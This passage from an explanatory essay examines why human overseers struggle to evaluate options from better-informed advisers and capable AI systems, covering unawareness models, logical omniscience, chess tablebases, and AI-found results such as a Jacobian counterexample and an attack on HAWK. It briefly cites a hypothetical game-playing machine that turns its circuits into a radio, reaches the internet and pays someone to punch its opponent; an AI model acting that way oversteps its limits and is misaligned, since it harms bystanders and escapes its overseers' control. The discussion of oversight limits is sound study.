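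The theory predicts that information will unravel in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment, and the results fit. But Li and Schipper found a different cause from the one in the theory, where buyers go wrong because sellers with something to hide keep quiet. In the experiment, the difference between treatments came from sellers who naively raised the feature and buyers who were then confused.

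A buyer who has just learned that the feature exists could struggle to interpret a message that lists all four combinations. If she takes it at face value and treats them as equally likely, buying two units gives her the best average, 23.5 yuan. If she follows the unraveling argument, she assumes the worst and buys one. She might also ask why the seller mentioned the feature. A seller with a 2 and feature *a* would have done better to keep quiet, and one with a 3 and feature *a* would have said so outright. No sensible seller has much reason to send this message, so the buyer may be unable to work out what the seller was thinking.

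The previous section's models assume that people reason faultlessly about a possibility once they become aware of it. These buyers had only a table of sixteen numbers and one message to interpret, far less than a 4,000-step schedule, and they still had trouble. Telling them about the feature made them aware of it, but left them with a problem they couldn't reliably solve on the spot.

Some of the newly aware buyers' confusion may have come from missing information about the rules, which a sentence of explanation could have fixed. Buyers in the control treatment saw the payoff table on a separate screen before the message came, and in the Chinese samples they also read there that anything the seller said about the feature had to be true. Newly aware buyers saw the table and the message together on a screen that left out this rule, though in one of the Chinese samples it included a reminder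 that the message had to contain the true quality number. Practice might also have helped, as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but an overseer usually gets no practice with a consideration she has only just heard of.

### A contractor who knows more about costs than his client

An overseer often hires someone who knows more than she does. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a client who hires a contractor without having thought of every possible level of his costs. One example is an economics professor having her house remodelled. Before the client makes an offer, the contractor can tell her that other cost levels exist. He doesn't tell her which level is his, and she wouldn't necessarily believe him if he did.

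In their model she can buy different quantities, but a single job is enough to show the main results. Suppose the job is worth 6 to her, the contractor's cost is 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, and she offers a whole-number payment that he can take or leave.

At first she considers only costs of 0.99 and 1.99, which she thinks equally likely. Offering 2 gets the job done in both cases and leaves her with 4. Offering 1 leaves her with 5, but only half the time, so she offers 2. A contractor whose cost is 2.99 has to turn this down. If he tells her that costs can be as high as 2.99, and she now thinks all three levels equally likely, her best offer is 3, and he gets the job. Offering 3 leaves her with 3 for certain, while offering 2 leaves her with 4 only two times in three. The cheaper contractors would also like her to know about the high cost, since each of them would then receive 3 instead of 2.

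Francetich and Schipper prove that when the client has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with those costs wants to tell her, because otherwise he gets no work. When there are just three cost levels, contractors at the two lower levels also want to tell her. With more than three, some cheaper contractors may not, because learning about higher costs can lead her to focus on expensive contractors and stop designing a contract that suits the cheap ones.

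Now suppose she has overlooked the low cost of 0.99 instead, and considers only 1.99, with probability 0.7, and 2.99, with probability 0.3. She offers 3, which leaves her with 3 for certain, because an offer of 2 would leave her with only 2.8 on average. If someone told her about the low cost and she gave it a probability of 0.5, keeping the old odds between the other two, an offer of 2 would succeed 85 percent of the time and leave her with 3.4 on average, so she would cut her offer to 2.

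No contractor gains from telling the client about low costs she has overlooked. The profit of the contractor whose cost is 0.99 would fall from 2.01 to 1.01, and the one whose cost is 2.99 would lose the job. Francetich and Schipper find the same in their full model. When the client has overlooked only low costs, no type of contractor raises her awareness, and she learns nothing from their silence.

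The hospital overseer's missing supplier is an example of this. If her contractor charges the usual price for fittings and knows a firm that sells them for less, he has no reason to mention the firm. He may readily tell her about asbestos, difficult access and anything else that could raise the price of the job. She could easily take this as a sign that he is candid in general, when he is telling her only what earns him more.

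People who are already well informed may also be told more. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, model a financial expert who knows of more possible states of the world than the investor he advises. He reveals all of them to an investor who already has many in mind, but only some or none to an investor who has few and so most needs to be told.

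### Requiring disclosure

If the adviser won't volunteer the option, a law or contract can require him to. Li, Peitz and Zhao distinguish policies that only make consumers aware of a product's characteristics from policies that require full disclosure. In the two-feature example, making buyers aware should be enough. A label saying "these goods may have feature *a* or feature *b*" doesn't reveal which features a particular item has. But a buyer who has read it can treat a seller's silence about a feature as a bad sign, and unraveling then leads sellers to disclose.

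The experiment is a reason to ask for more than the label. Buyers who have just learned of the feature may not draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence about it, so it would be safer to make the seller state which feature the goods have. In Li, Peitz and Zhao's model, mandatory disclosure makes unaware consumers better off if the firm's decision about whether to enter the market stays the same. That condition matters because the firm expects less profit when more consumers are aware from the start, and it may not enter if it expects too little.

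The person who writes a disclosure duty need not be the person it protects. A legislator who knows about restaurant ratings can require restaurants to display them, which protects customers who have never heard of ratings. An overseer who writes her own contract can't do the same for a feature she has never thought of, but she can name a category that includes it. "Tell me every supplier you found that is cheaper than the one you recommend" would have covered the firm two towns away, although she had never heard of it, but not a flood risk. A broader clause such as "tell me anything that would change my mind" covers everything but is hard to enforce, because she would have to find out later both what the contractor left out and that he knew it at the time.

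The procurement economists Herweg and Schmidt (2020) propose a scheme in which a seller can report flaws in a building's design to a neutral arbitrator, without anyone having to describe the possible flaws in advance. Francetich and Schipper point out that the scheme works only if people can verify the flaws afterwards, and that people in real projects often disagree about them.

Very broad disclosure duties also produce more information than anyone can read. Bar-Gill, in *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities*, argues that when a product has many dimensions and informing people about all of them is costly, sellers can steer even rational buyers who draw the right conclusions from what is left out. A seller could do this in many ways with a hospital refit, but not with a battery whose only selling point is its known lifespan.

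### Asking what else there is

An overseer who hasn't thought of floods can't ask about them. She can ask the contractor what else he considered, but the answer "nothing else" is hard to interpret.

Unraveling works because a seller whose product is good can prove it, which makes silence suspicious. An honest contractor who has told her everything usually can't prove that he has. He gives the same answer as a contractor who is hiding the cheap supplier, so it would be unfair of her to treat that answer as a confession. Asking will help if the contractor hadn't thought to mention the supplier or is unwilling to lie outright, but it does little if he has decided to keep quiet and doesn't mind lying.

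She could offer a reward for new information. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025) describes such a scheme by Piermont, which has repeated rounds. In each round, an expert decides whether to reveal something the decision maker hadn't thought of. She takes it into account and proposes a new contract, which he can accept or reject.

A reward has to make up for what the expert loses by speaking. In the example with the overlooked low cost, the contractor whose cost is 0.99 loses 1 when the client's offer falls from 3 to 2. Once the client knows about the low cost, she values that knowledge at 0.4, the difference between 3.4 and 3. The contractor would need a fee of more than 1 to tell her, which is more than she gains. So in some cases the client can phrase the question perfectly well, but paying for the answer would leave her worse off.

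### Asking someone else

A rival may have a reason to tell her what the first adviser would rather she didn't know. In the example with the two features, a single seller mentions the feature only if he has a 3 with feature *a*. If one seller in four has one, a buyer who deals with one seller has a one-in-four chance of hearing about the feature. If she hears from five unrelated sellers, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76 percent. One mention is enough, because once she knows about the feature, she can treat the other sellers' silence about it as a bad sign.

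In an experiment by Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, reported in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, sellers disclosed more when they had competitors. Buyers accounted for sellers' selective reporting, but not fully.

A rival contractor can help the client even if nobody tells her anything. Suppose two contractors with costs of 0.99 and 1.99 bid for her job in an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Each does best by bidding his own cost, so she pays 1.99 instead of 3, even if she never learns that a cost of 0.99 was possible.

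The price alone is not enough when bidders know things about the job that affect one another's costs. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) therefore adds a stage to the auction in which a mediator collects everything the bidders have in mind and reports it to all of them. They revise their bids until nobody has anything to add. A bidder can receive compensation for being the only one to raise something the others missed, even if he loses the contract.

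Of the remedies here, using rivals requires the least from the overseer. She doesn't have to name the missing option or its category, or even suspect that one is missing. But the rivals need different interests, or at least something to gain from exposing one another. If every contractor in town buys from the same expensive supplier and receives a commission from it, a second opinion will match the first. The rivals also need to know different things. The auction with a mediator finds the best outcome given what the bidders collectively know, and two planning systems that search the same catalogue will both miss a supplier who isn't in it.

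## Knowing the moves but not what follows from them

The remedies for a silent adviser don't help an overseer who already has the whole 4,000-step schedule but can't tell what it is worth. In the ordinary model of knowledge, anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them, so describing this overseer requires a different model.

### Why the ordinary model solves every sudoku

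Someone who knows the rules of sudoku and has read the printed digits has all the information she needs to fill in the grid. In the ordinary model, she knows whatever is true in every case she considers possible, and those cases are the completed grids that fit the rules and the digits. A proper sudoku has only one such grid, so the model implies that she knows the solution as soon as she has read the puzzle.

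Logicians call a person *logically omniscient* if she knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what she knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give computer security as a field where the assumption of logical omniscience fails. Some codes are safe only because eavesdroppers can't factor very large numbers. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would know the factors as soon as she saw the number.

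A model that assumes the overseer is logically omniscient cannot represent her finding the schedule too hard to evaluate. A modeller who sees a real overseer reject the schedule therefore has to conclude that the overseer lacked some information or wanted something else.

### One logic for two kinds of gap

In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a logic that allows for this. The modeller keeps the possible cases, which logicians call worlds, and adds a list of the statements that the person is aware of. The person *implicitly* believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible. She *explicitly* believes a statement if she implicitly believes it and it is on her list.

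Suppose the top-left cell of the sudoku has to be a 7. The solver implicitly believes this from the start, because it is true in the only grid that fits the clues, but she explicitly believes it only once "the top-left cell is a 7" is on her list.

Fagin and Halpern's definition leaves open what puts a statement on a person's list. It could be that she has the concepts the statement uses. Halpern and Pucella give the example of someone thinking about the possible outcomes of an attack on Iraq, who may be unable even to conceive of some of them. Or it could be that she can work out in the time available whether the statement is true. In their example of this, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know what method Eve uses, but she can still put the message on Eve's list in some possible worlds, leave it off in others, and give each group of worlds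 a probability.

The second reading uses "aware" in an unusual sense. The solver may be looking at the top-left cell and wondering whether it is a 7, yet under the logic she would still count as unaware of that statement. In the sense used here for overseers, she is aware of the statement but uncertain whether it is true.

A formal condition separates the two readings. *Primitive propositions* are the basic statements from which longer ones are built with words like "and", "or" and "not". Awareness is *generated by primitive propositions* if a person is aware of a statement exactly when she is aware of every basic statement in it. Anyone who is aware of *p* and *q* is then aware of "*p* and *q*", "*p* but not *q*" and every longer combination of the two. This is reasonable if awareness means having the concepts, because someone who understands what lawsuits and innovations are can understand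 "a lawsuit but no innovation".

The condition is unreasonable for someone who is short of time. A sudoku has 729 basic statements, one for each digit in each of the 81 cells, and a child can understand all of them. If awareness is generated by these statements, the child is aware of everything anyone could say about the grid. Her explicit beliefs would then match her implicit ones, so she would again know the solution at a glance.

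In general, suppose a person explicitly believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Both are true in every world she considers possible, so *q* is too. Since she is aware of "if *p* then *q*", she is aware of every basic statement in *q*, and therefore of *q* itself. So she explicitly believes *q*, which makes her logically omniscient about everything her vocabulary covers. To represent someone who hasn't solved the puzzle yet, the modeller has to drop the condition that she is aware of every statement built from basic statements she is aware of. The modeller can then leave "the top-left cell is a 7" off the list of statements she is aware of, although she understands every part of it.

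Halpern and Pucella observe that essentially all the standard economic models of unawareness can be understood as versions of this logic with the condition in place, so a buyer in those models who hears about lawsuits immediately sees what they mean for the price of the firm. The condition also suggests asking, when an overseer has missed an option, whether any basic part of it was new to her. The firm two towns away was new to her in the supplier example, but she could read all 4,000 lines of the schedule without finding anything she hadn't already understood.

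### Modelling someone who is stuck

Halpern and Pucella compare the awareness approach with three others. The simplest lists the statements a person knows, but doesn't help anyone work out which statements belong on the list. In *algorithmic knowledge*, a person has a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for each statement, and she knows the statements for which it returns "yes". Researchers use this approach to model eavesdroppers who can take messages apart and decrypt any for which they have the key, but can't break a code. If such an eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted message and later its key, her procedure returns "yes" for the statement that she has the contents, but it doesn't if she has only the encrypted message.

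Algorithmic knowledge would suit the hospital overseer if we knew how she checked the steps. She might compare every pair of steps that use the same room and check nothing else. She would then notice two crews booked into one ward on the same day, but miss a delay that builds up over forty steps.

In the *impossible worlds* approach, a person can consider a world possible even though it breaks the laws of logic or arithmetic. Halpern and Pucella's main example is again Alice, who can't tell whether a long number *n* is prime. Suppose that *n* is prime.

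| Approach | How it represents Alice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | In every world *n* is prime, but "*n* is prime" is not on her list | She never considers it possible that *n* is not prime |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Her procedure answers "?" | The modeller has to know her procedure |
| Impossible worlds | *n* is prime in one world and not in another | The modeller has to decide what the impossible world is like |

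If the modeller allows a person to consider no worlds possible, all four approaches can represent any finite collection of beliefs. In the awareness approach, for example, every statement is then trivially true in all the worlds she considers possible, so her list alone determines what she believes. If she must consider at least one world possible, the awareness approach cannot represent contradictory beliefs, such as those of a manager who believes from page 3 of a plan that a ward reopens in June, and from page 90 that it doesn't.

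The approaches differ more when probabilities are involved. In the awareness approach, "*n* is prime" is true in every world, so its probability is 1, and Alice can't be 50 percent sure of it even though she has no idea whether it is true. Yet in the game that paid $10 for a correct answer about a long number, the player's best choice depended on whether she was more than 55 percent sure. Impossible worlds allow this kind of partial confidence, because Alice can give half her probability to a world where *n* is prime and half to a world where it has factors.

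The overseer deciding whether to trust the planning system is in Alice's position. The overseer thought the schedule was worth either 10 or −20, and she had to be more than 90 percent sure it was worth 10 before choosing it. But if the steps and their odds determine what the schedule is worth to her, one of those values is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for a prime number to have factors other than 1 and itself. Her calculation of when to defer to the system was sensible, but it required her to consider an impossible world.

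Impossible worlds also give the modeller an uncomfortable amount of freedom. The only general restriction on probabilities in this approach is that each lies between 0 and 1, so a person could give 0.8 to a statement and 0.8 to its opposite. It can also be hard to say what an impossible world contains. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, but it is unclear what 7 times 13 equals in a world where that is true. Alice would discover that this world was impossible if she looked at it carefully, so the modeller has to assume that she doesn't.

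None of these approaches explains why one question is harder than another. The modeller has to take that explanation from elsewhere, such as the theory of computation or evidence about how people reason.

### Is a chess player unaware of a winning line?

Chess players know all the possible moves but not all the consequences. Halpern and Rêgo count this as "lack of awareness" if the term can mean "unable to compute". They suggest representing a player as someone who looks some way ahead and covers the rest with a virtual move. They compare this to chess programs, which search to a certain depth and then score the position they have reached.

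This could reasonably be called unawareness. A player who loses her queen to a knight she overlooked never considered the knight's move, so she gave it no probability at all, which is different from being uncertain about it. If a friend had pointed at the knight, she would have seen the danger immediately, just as Walt ran to the car when Pat mentioned it. She also couldn't have kept every possibility in mind. If each side has thirty legal moves at every turn, the next two moves by each player can go 810,000 ways.

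On the other hand, the player has every concept she needs, and could have found the losing line herself by moving the pieces around. She can also ask "does White win from here?" unaided, whereas a buyer who has never thought of lawsuits can't ask about them. Pointing out the best move often doesn't help her. A weak player told that bishop to h1 is best may look at the bishop for an hour and still not see why.

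The argument for calling a player's failure unawareness is convincing when she misses a particular line of play, but not when she can't work out who is winning. A line can escape her attention, and attention is one of the three things that Fritz and Lederman say "aware" can mean. A hint is then enough for her to see it. But she had the question of who is winning in mind from the start. If we call her failure to answer it unawareness too, we will expect a hint to fix it, and usually it won't.

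### Wins that nobody can follow

Chess also has options that people can't evaluate even when they can see every move. An *endgame tablebase* is a computer-generated table that gives the correct result for every position with a given small number of pieces. The program that builds it starts from every position in which one side is checkmated. It then marks the positions from which the other side can give checkmate in one move, then those in which the defender can't avoid such a position, and continues working backwards in this way. Any positions still unmarked at the end are draws.

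A player can understand this procedure in a few minutes. Complete tables exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions, and work on eight-piece tables continues.

The longest known forced win is an eight-piece position in which White needs 584 moves. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist who computes tablebases, found it, and ChessBase (2022) reported it. He counts moves until a capture or promotion leads to a simpler ending that White is also winning. He prefers this to counting to checkmate because a long mate can include moves that add no difficulty. The record seven-piece mate takes 549 moves, but the hard part begins only after White promotes a pawn on move 6. In a tournament, these wins would usually be draws, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

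The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé printed all the moves of an earlier 517-move record in *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), an entry in his online diary. In the same diary, he called the play in a 330-move win "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful". White's knight stands still for 76 moves in that game and later for another 54. Krabbé has said that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

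That is a writer's opinion of what grandmasters can do, and probably exaggerated, since they would at least see why some of the moves avoid losing a piece. But experts have certainly misjudged much shorter endings. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a player with only a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or give mate. According to Lichess, the free chess site, analysts took about thirty years to reach a convincing verdict on a single bishop move in an ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, even though anyone who followed the match could have tried the move on a board.

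An ending can be very long and still be within human understanding. Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, but the endgame specialist Alexey Troitsky analysed this ending in depth without a computer. ChessBase notes that tablebases later confirmed much of his analysis.

Even a complete list of moves leaves out most of what a player would need to check a long win. Krabbé's 517 moves are a single line in which Black holds out as long as possible. To know that White is winning, the player would also need a good reply to every other defence. If Black had only two reasonable moves at each turn, there would be more than a million lines after twenty turns. Many of these lines lead to the same positions, which makes a table possible, but the complete seven-piece table still takes up 18.4 terabytes in a compact format.

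She will still win if she copies the table's moves. This is deferential approval, because she would also copy any error in the table. She may have good reasons to trust it. Programmers check that each entry agrees with the entries one move later, and two independent programs checked the 584-move win. These checks can make her confident that White is winning without showing her why the knight has to stay where it is.

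### Failing to find and failing to evaluate

A chess program can also find the best move without being able to evaluate it. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an ending in which Black has only one winning move, rook to a2. A strong program on a laptop picked this move after a minute but rated Black as only slightly better. Someone relying on the program would have had the right move without learning that it wins.

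The reverse is also common. A hard sudoku might take an evening to solve, but checking a finished one only means checking nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Two discoveries made public in July 2026 show how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check it.

The first concerns maps that turn three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. The *Jacobian conjecture* was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. In that case, no two points could ever land in the same place. (The conjecture covers any number of dimensions, and the map here is for three.)

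Mathematicians usually date the conjecture to 1939. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, found the same statement in an earlier paper, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* takes the story back to Ludwig Kraus in 1884. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable, an AI model from Anthropic. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

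- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer can confirm in moments. But the map sends two different points to the same place. Setting *x* and *y* to 0 and *z* to −1/4 gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Setting *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2 gives the same result. Here 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, which is 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points.

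In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample an "extremely quick verification". He also explains why nobody was likely to find the map by trying out formulas. For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 quantities would have to cancel to make the determinant constant, and each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. The whole example fits into one social media post, and Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that this brevity made it easy to check. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with proof-checking software.

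Strictly speaking, mathematicians were aware of this option. The conjecture is that no such map exists, so everyone working on it had the possibility in mind, and the formulas use only school algebra. But they couldn't find the map, and once someone showed it to them, they needed no further help to see that the conjecture was false.

Seeing why the map works took more effort. Tao relates it to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear expression, so there are three ways to get the same cubic. This is why the map can send three points, the two above and one more, to the same point. However, Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction. People can therefore be certain that the conjecture fails in three dimensions before anyone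 fully understands why.

The second discovery was an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The attack exploits a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Experts already had this kind of attack in mind. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme, but they hadn't settled whether finding one was feasible.

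For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The published code is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server (The Hacker News, 2026), so a sceptic can generate a key and check whether the program recovers it. Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it in July. Anthropic says that restoring the original level of security would mean doubling HAWK's key size, which would remove many of the scheme's attractions.

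Finding an option can depend on judging half-formed ideas correctly. When two copies of the model looked into the idea behind the HAWK attack, one rejected it too early as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work. If the first copy had worked alone, the search might have failed even though the right idea had come up.

Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, took much longer to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and the weakened version has seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The model found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. Nobody can test the attack by running it, because it needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so the researchers had to follow the argument instead.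 They knew of the attack as soon as they read it, but they spent several hundred hours evaluating it and writing it up.

An overseer can sometimes ask for an option in a form she can test, but she can't easily do this when the system's answer is that something doesn't exist. After two years without a successful attack, HAWK's reviewers still had no test that could show the scheme was safe, and it turned out to be unsafe. The Jacobian conjecture is still open in two dimensions, where a counterexample might again fit in a social media post but a proof that none exists could be very long. If the planning system tells the hospital overseer that steps 212 and 3,090 need the same crane on the same morning, she can look up both steps, but if it tells her that the schedule has no serious problems, she can look up as many steps as she likes and still not know whether that is true.

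## Options that rest on unknown facts or unknown concepts

The hospital overseer had all the information she needed to work out the value of the 4,000-step schedule, but she lacked the time and ability to do it. She couldn't evaluate some other options however long she thought about them, because their value depends on something she doesn't know and can't deduce.

### An air conditioner in the 11th century

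Suppose an 11th-century householder wants to cool his house. He would understand a suggestion to run cool river water over the floors. But if someone showed him a drawing of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to think that the machine would cool anything, even though he could see every pipe.

Arbital is an online reference work that covers AI alignment. Its entry *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent *strongly cognitively uncontainable* for us if it knows facts we don't and can use them to form plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as good. Even someone who heard the exact plan would not expect it to work until she learned those facts.

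The words "in advance" matter because an hour next to a working air conditioner would convince the householder without any explanation. A trial is often the easiest way to judge such an option if a failed trial would do little harm, which is true of an air conditioner but not of a medicine that might kill him.

Chess computers are unpredictable for a different reason. Anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its opponents still knew all the rules that made its moves good. Arbital adds that a program can also surprise people without being better than they are, if it searches options they rarely consider.

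How often an overseer should expect to encounter an option like the air conditioner depends on the subject. Nobody can find a surprising move in noughts and crosses, because people can already play it perfectly. Human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and past discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising, so a capable system might well find more. History also gives some reason to expect surprises, since people in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

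However, people know some subjects very well. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing them. There is also a weak argument from astronomy that even very advanced minds can't find a way to travel faster than light. If the laws of physics allowed it, it would be even harder to explain why no other civilisation has reached us.

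The argument from well-understood subjects is the strongest of these, but it works only while the system stays within the subject. Physicists have turned lead into gold, but they used particle accelerators instead of chemistry. In Arbital's example, a machine playing noughts and crosses uses its circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An overseer who knows the building trade thoroughly can be fairly sure that a planning system won't find a new way to hang a door, but she has less reason to be sure about its plan for persuading the surgeons to move out.

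### What the householder is missing

An air conditioner boils a liquid indoors and condenses it outdoors. At low pressure the liquid boils even in a cool room, taking heat from the room. A compressor then squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot enough to give off heat outside and turn back into liquid.

The householder knows that a wet cloth feels cool as it dries, so he is close to understanding the indoor half. He doesn't know that some liquids boil in a cool room, but someone could show him this fact. He also doesn't know that squeezing a vapour heats it, a law connecting two things he understands. An explanation of whether something will work can leave out much of how to build it. He has no concept of electricity, for example, but he can judge the machine without one, because a water wheel could in principle drive the compressor.

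| What the person lacks | Example | What she would need |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The cheapest supplier is about to go bankrupt | To hear the fact and be able to check it |
| A law connecting things she understands | Squeezing a vapour heats it | To learn the law and have a reason to believe it |
| A concept she could learn | Electricity | Teaching, which may take years |
| A concept no human could acquire | Unknown, if there are any | No explanation would be enough |

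A missing fact is usually the easiest of the four to supply, and the other three take longer to explain. If the planning system recommends a supplier that charges 100 instead of one that charges 90, the overseer will probably object until she learns that the cheaper firm is about to close, which she can confirm with a phone call.

### A law that connects two familiar things

Suppose the overseer can buy fittings today for 100 or wait until tomorrow, when they will cost either 110 or 80. She thinks the two prices are equally likely, so she expects to pay 95 on average and decides to wait. The planning system recommends buying today. She knows that interest rates are low, and she understands what interest rates and prices are. But she doesn't know that, in this market, a low interest rate today means a high price tomorrow. If she did, she would buy today and save 10.

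The connection between rates and prices comes from an example by the economist Spyros Galanis, who studies what he calls unawareness of theorems. A theorem in his sense can be any rule of the form "if *A*, then *B*", and someone who knows it can rule out the case where *A* is true and *B* is false. Rates and prices can each be high or low, so the overseer starts with four combinations. The rule eliminates "low rate, low price", so once she knows the rate is low, she can conclude that the price is high.

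In Galanis (2009), *Syntactic Foundations for Unawareness of Theorems*, the person who misses the connection has never thought of interest rates, so he lacks a concept as well as a law. The definitions in Galanis (2007), *Theorems and Unawareness*, also allow someone to lack only the law. Under these definitions, "is the rate low?", "is the price high?" and "which combinations of answers are impossible?" are separate questions, and a person can have the first two in mind without the third.

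The overseer has to learn from data, or from someone who knows, how interest rates and prices move together in a particular market. Although the word "theorem" could suggest that she only has to think harder, as she would with a sudoku, she can't work this out from the meanings of "interest rate" and "price".

Missing a law can also make her underestimate what other people know. *Unawareness of Theorems* gives the example of a man in a windowless basement while it rains outside. An observer who knows only about the basement reasons correctly from everything she has in mind, but wrongly concludes that the man can't know it is raining. A second observer knows that the basement has a computer connected to a camera on the street, and that the man knows this too, so she concludes that he can find out.

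The overseer might have dismissed the advice to move the generators to the roof, and she could make the same mistake about the planning system. If she thinks nobody can know tomorrow's price today, she will dismiss "buy today" as a guess.

She could also lose money to someone who knows the law. In Galanis's version of the Sherlock Holmes story, Watson gives the presence of an intruder a probability of one half and believes that Holmes is equally unsure. Holmes knows from the dog's silence that there was no intruder. Watson is therefore willing to bet at even odds, and he loses. In an ordinary model where both began with the same probabilities, Watson would learn something from Holmes's wish to bet. Here he doesn't, because he can't imagine how Holmes could have found out.

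### A concept she could learn

A person can lack a concept and know that she lacks it. *Partial Awareness*, by Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont, describes a buyer who has read a magazine article about quantum computers. She knows they can factor whole numbers faster than ordinary computers, but she has never heard of the qubit states they are based on.

Halpern and Piermont say that she is aware of the concept of a quantum computer but not of the property that defines it. Write *C* for "is a computer", *Q* for "is a quantum computer" and *QP* for the special quantum property. A machine *x* is a quantum computer exactly when it is a computer with that property:

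*Q*(*x*) ⇔ *C*(*x*) ∧ *QP*(*x*)

The buyer doesn't have *QP* in mind, but she knows there is some property *P* that could take its place in the formula. She can do quite a lot of reasoning with that. She can estimate what faster factoring would be worth to her. If she knows that whatever makes these computers special also makes them expensive to cool, she can budget for the cooling.

If there are two designs and only one suits her, she can't write the difference into a contract, like the buyer who had never thought of lawsuits. She can refuse to buy until the seller teaches her the difference, which works if she knows that he understands it. If she doesn't know that, his silence is as hard to interpret as a contractor's "nothing else".

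A substitute for the missing concept can sometimes protect her. If she knows that a certain company's machines all have the design she doesn't want, she can insist on a right to return her computer if it turns out to be the same kind, without understanding either design. The 11th-century householder could similarly agree to pay for the air conditioner only if, by noon, his room is colder than the river.

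Such a clause lets people buy things they don't understand, as most of us do every day. But it works only if someone can tell later whether the condition holds. A householder can feel whether a room is cold, but an overseer whose system promises that a new ventilation design will prevent infections over thirty years may not know whether it did until long after she has paid.

### What grasping adds

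Some logicians describe a person who lacks a concept by adding a condition about what the person *grasps*. Kubyshkina and Petrolo develop this idea in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), using an example adapted from Stalnaker about William III, who ruled England until 1702. William was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of a nuclear war.

Compare two statements:

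- England can avoid war with France.
- England can avoid war with France, and it either can or can't avoid a nuclear war with France.

The added words exclude nothing, so the two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances. A model that describes knowledge only in terms of possible circumstances therefore implies that William knew both or neither, even though he could think about only one of them.

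Kubyshkina and Petrolo distinguish two ways to be ignorant of whether a statement is true. A person may not grasp what the statement is about, or she may grasp it but think it could be either true or false. Until someone tells the householder what a compressor is, he is ignorant in the first way of whether a compressor heats vapour. After a short lesson about pumps, he understands the question but still doesn't know the answer. He may say "I don't know" both times, but he needs a lesson in the first case and evidence in the second.

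The condition doesn't help with the 4,000-step schedule. In this logic, as in the economists' models of unawareness, anyone who understands every part of a statement understands the whole, so an overseer who understands each step still counts as knowing what the schedule is worth.

The logic also lists only the subjects a person grasps now, so it doesn't distinguish William, who might have learned some nuclear physics from a patient teacher, from someone who never could. The philosopher Rik Peels reserves the term *complete ignorance* for ignorance of a truth that a person cannot even entertain. A newborn baby is completely ignorant of nearly everything, but it is unclear whether any truth is beyond every human adult.

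### Are some concepts closed to humans?

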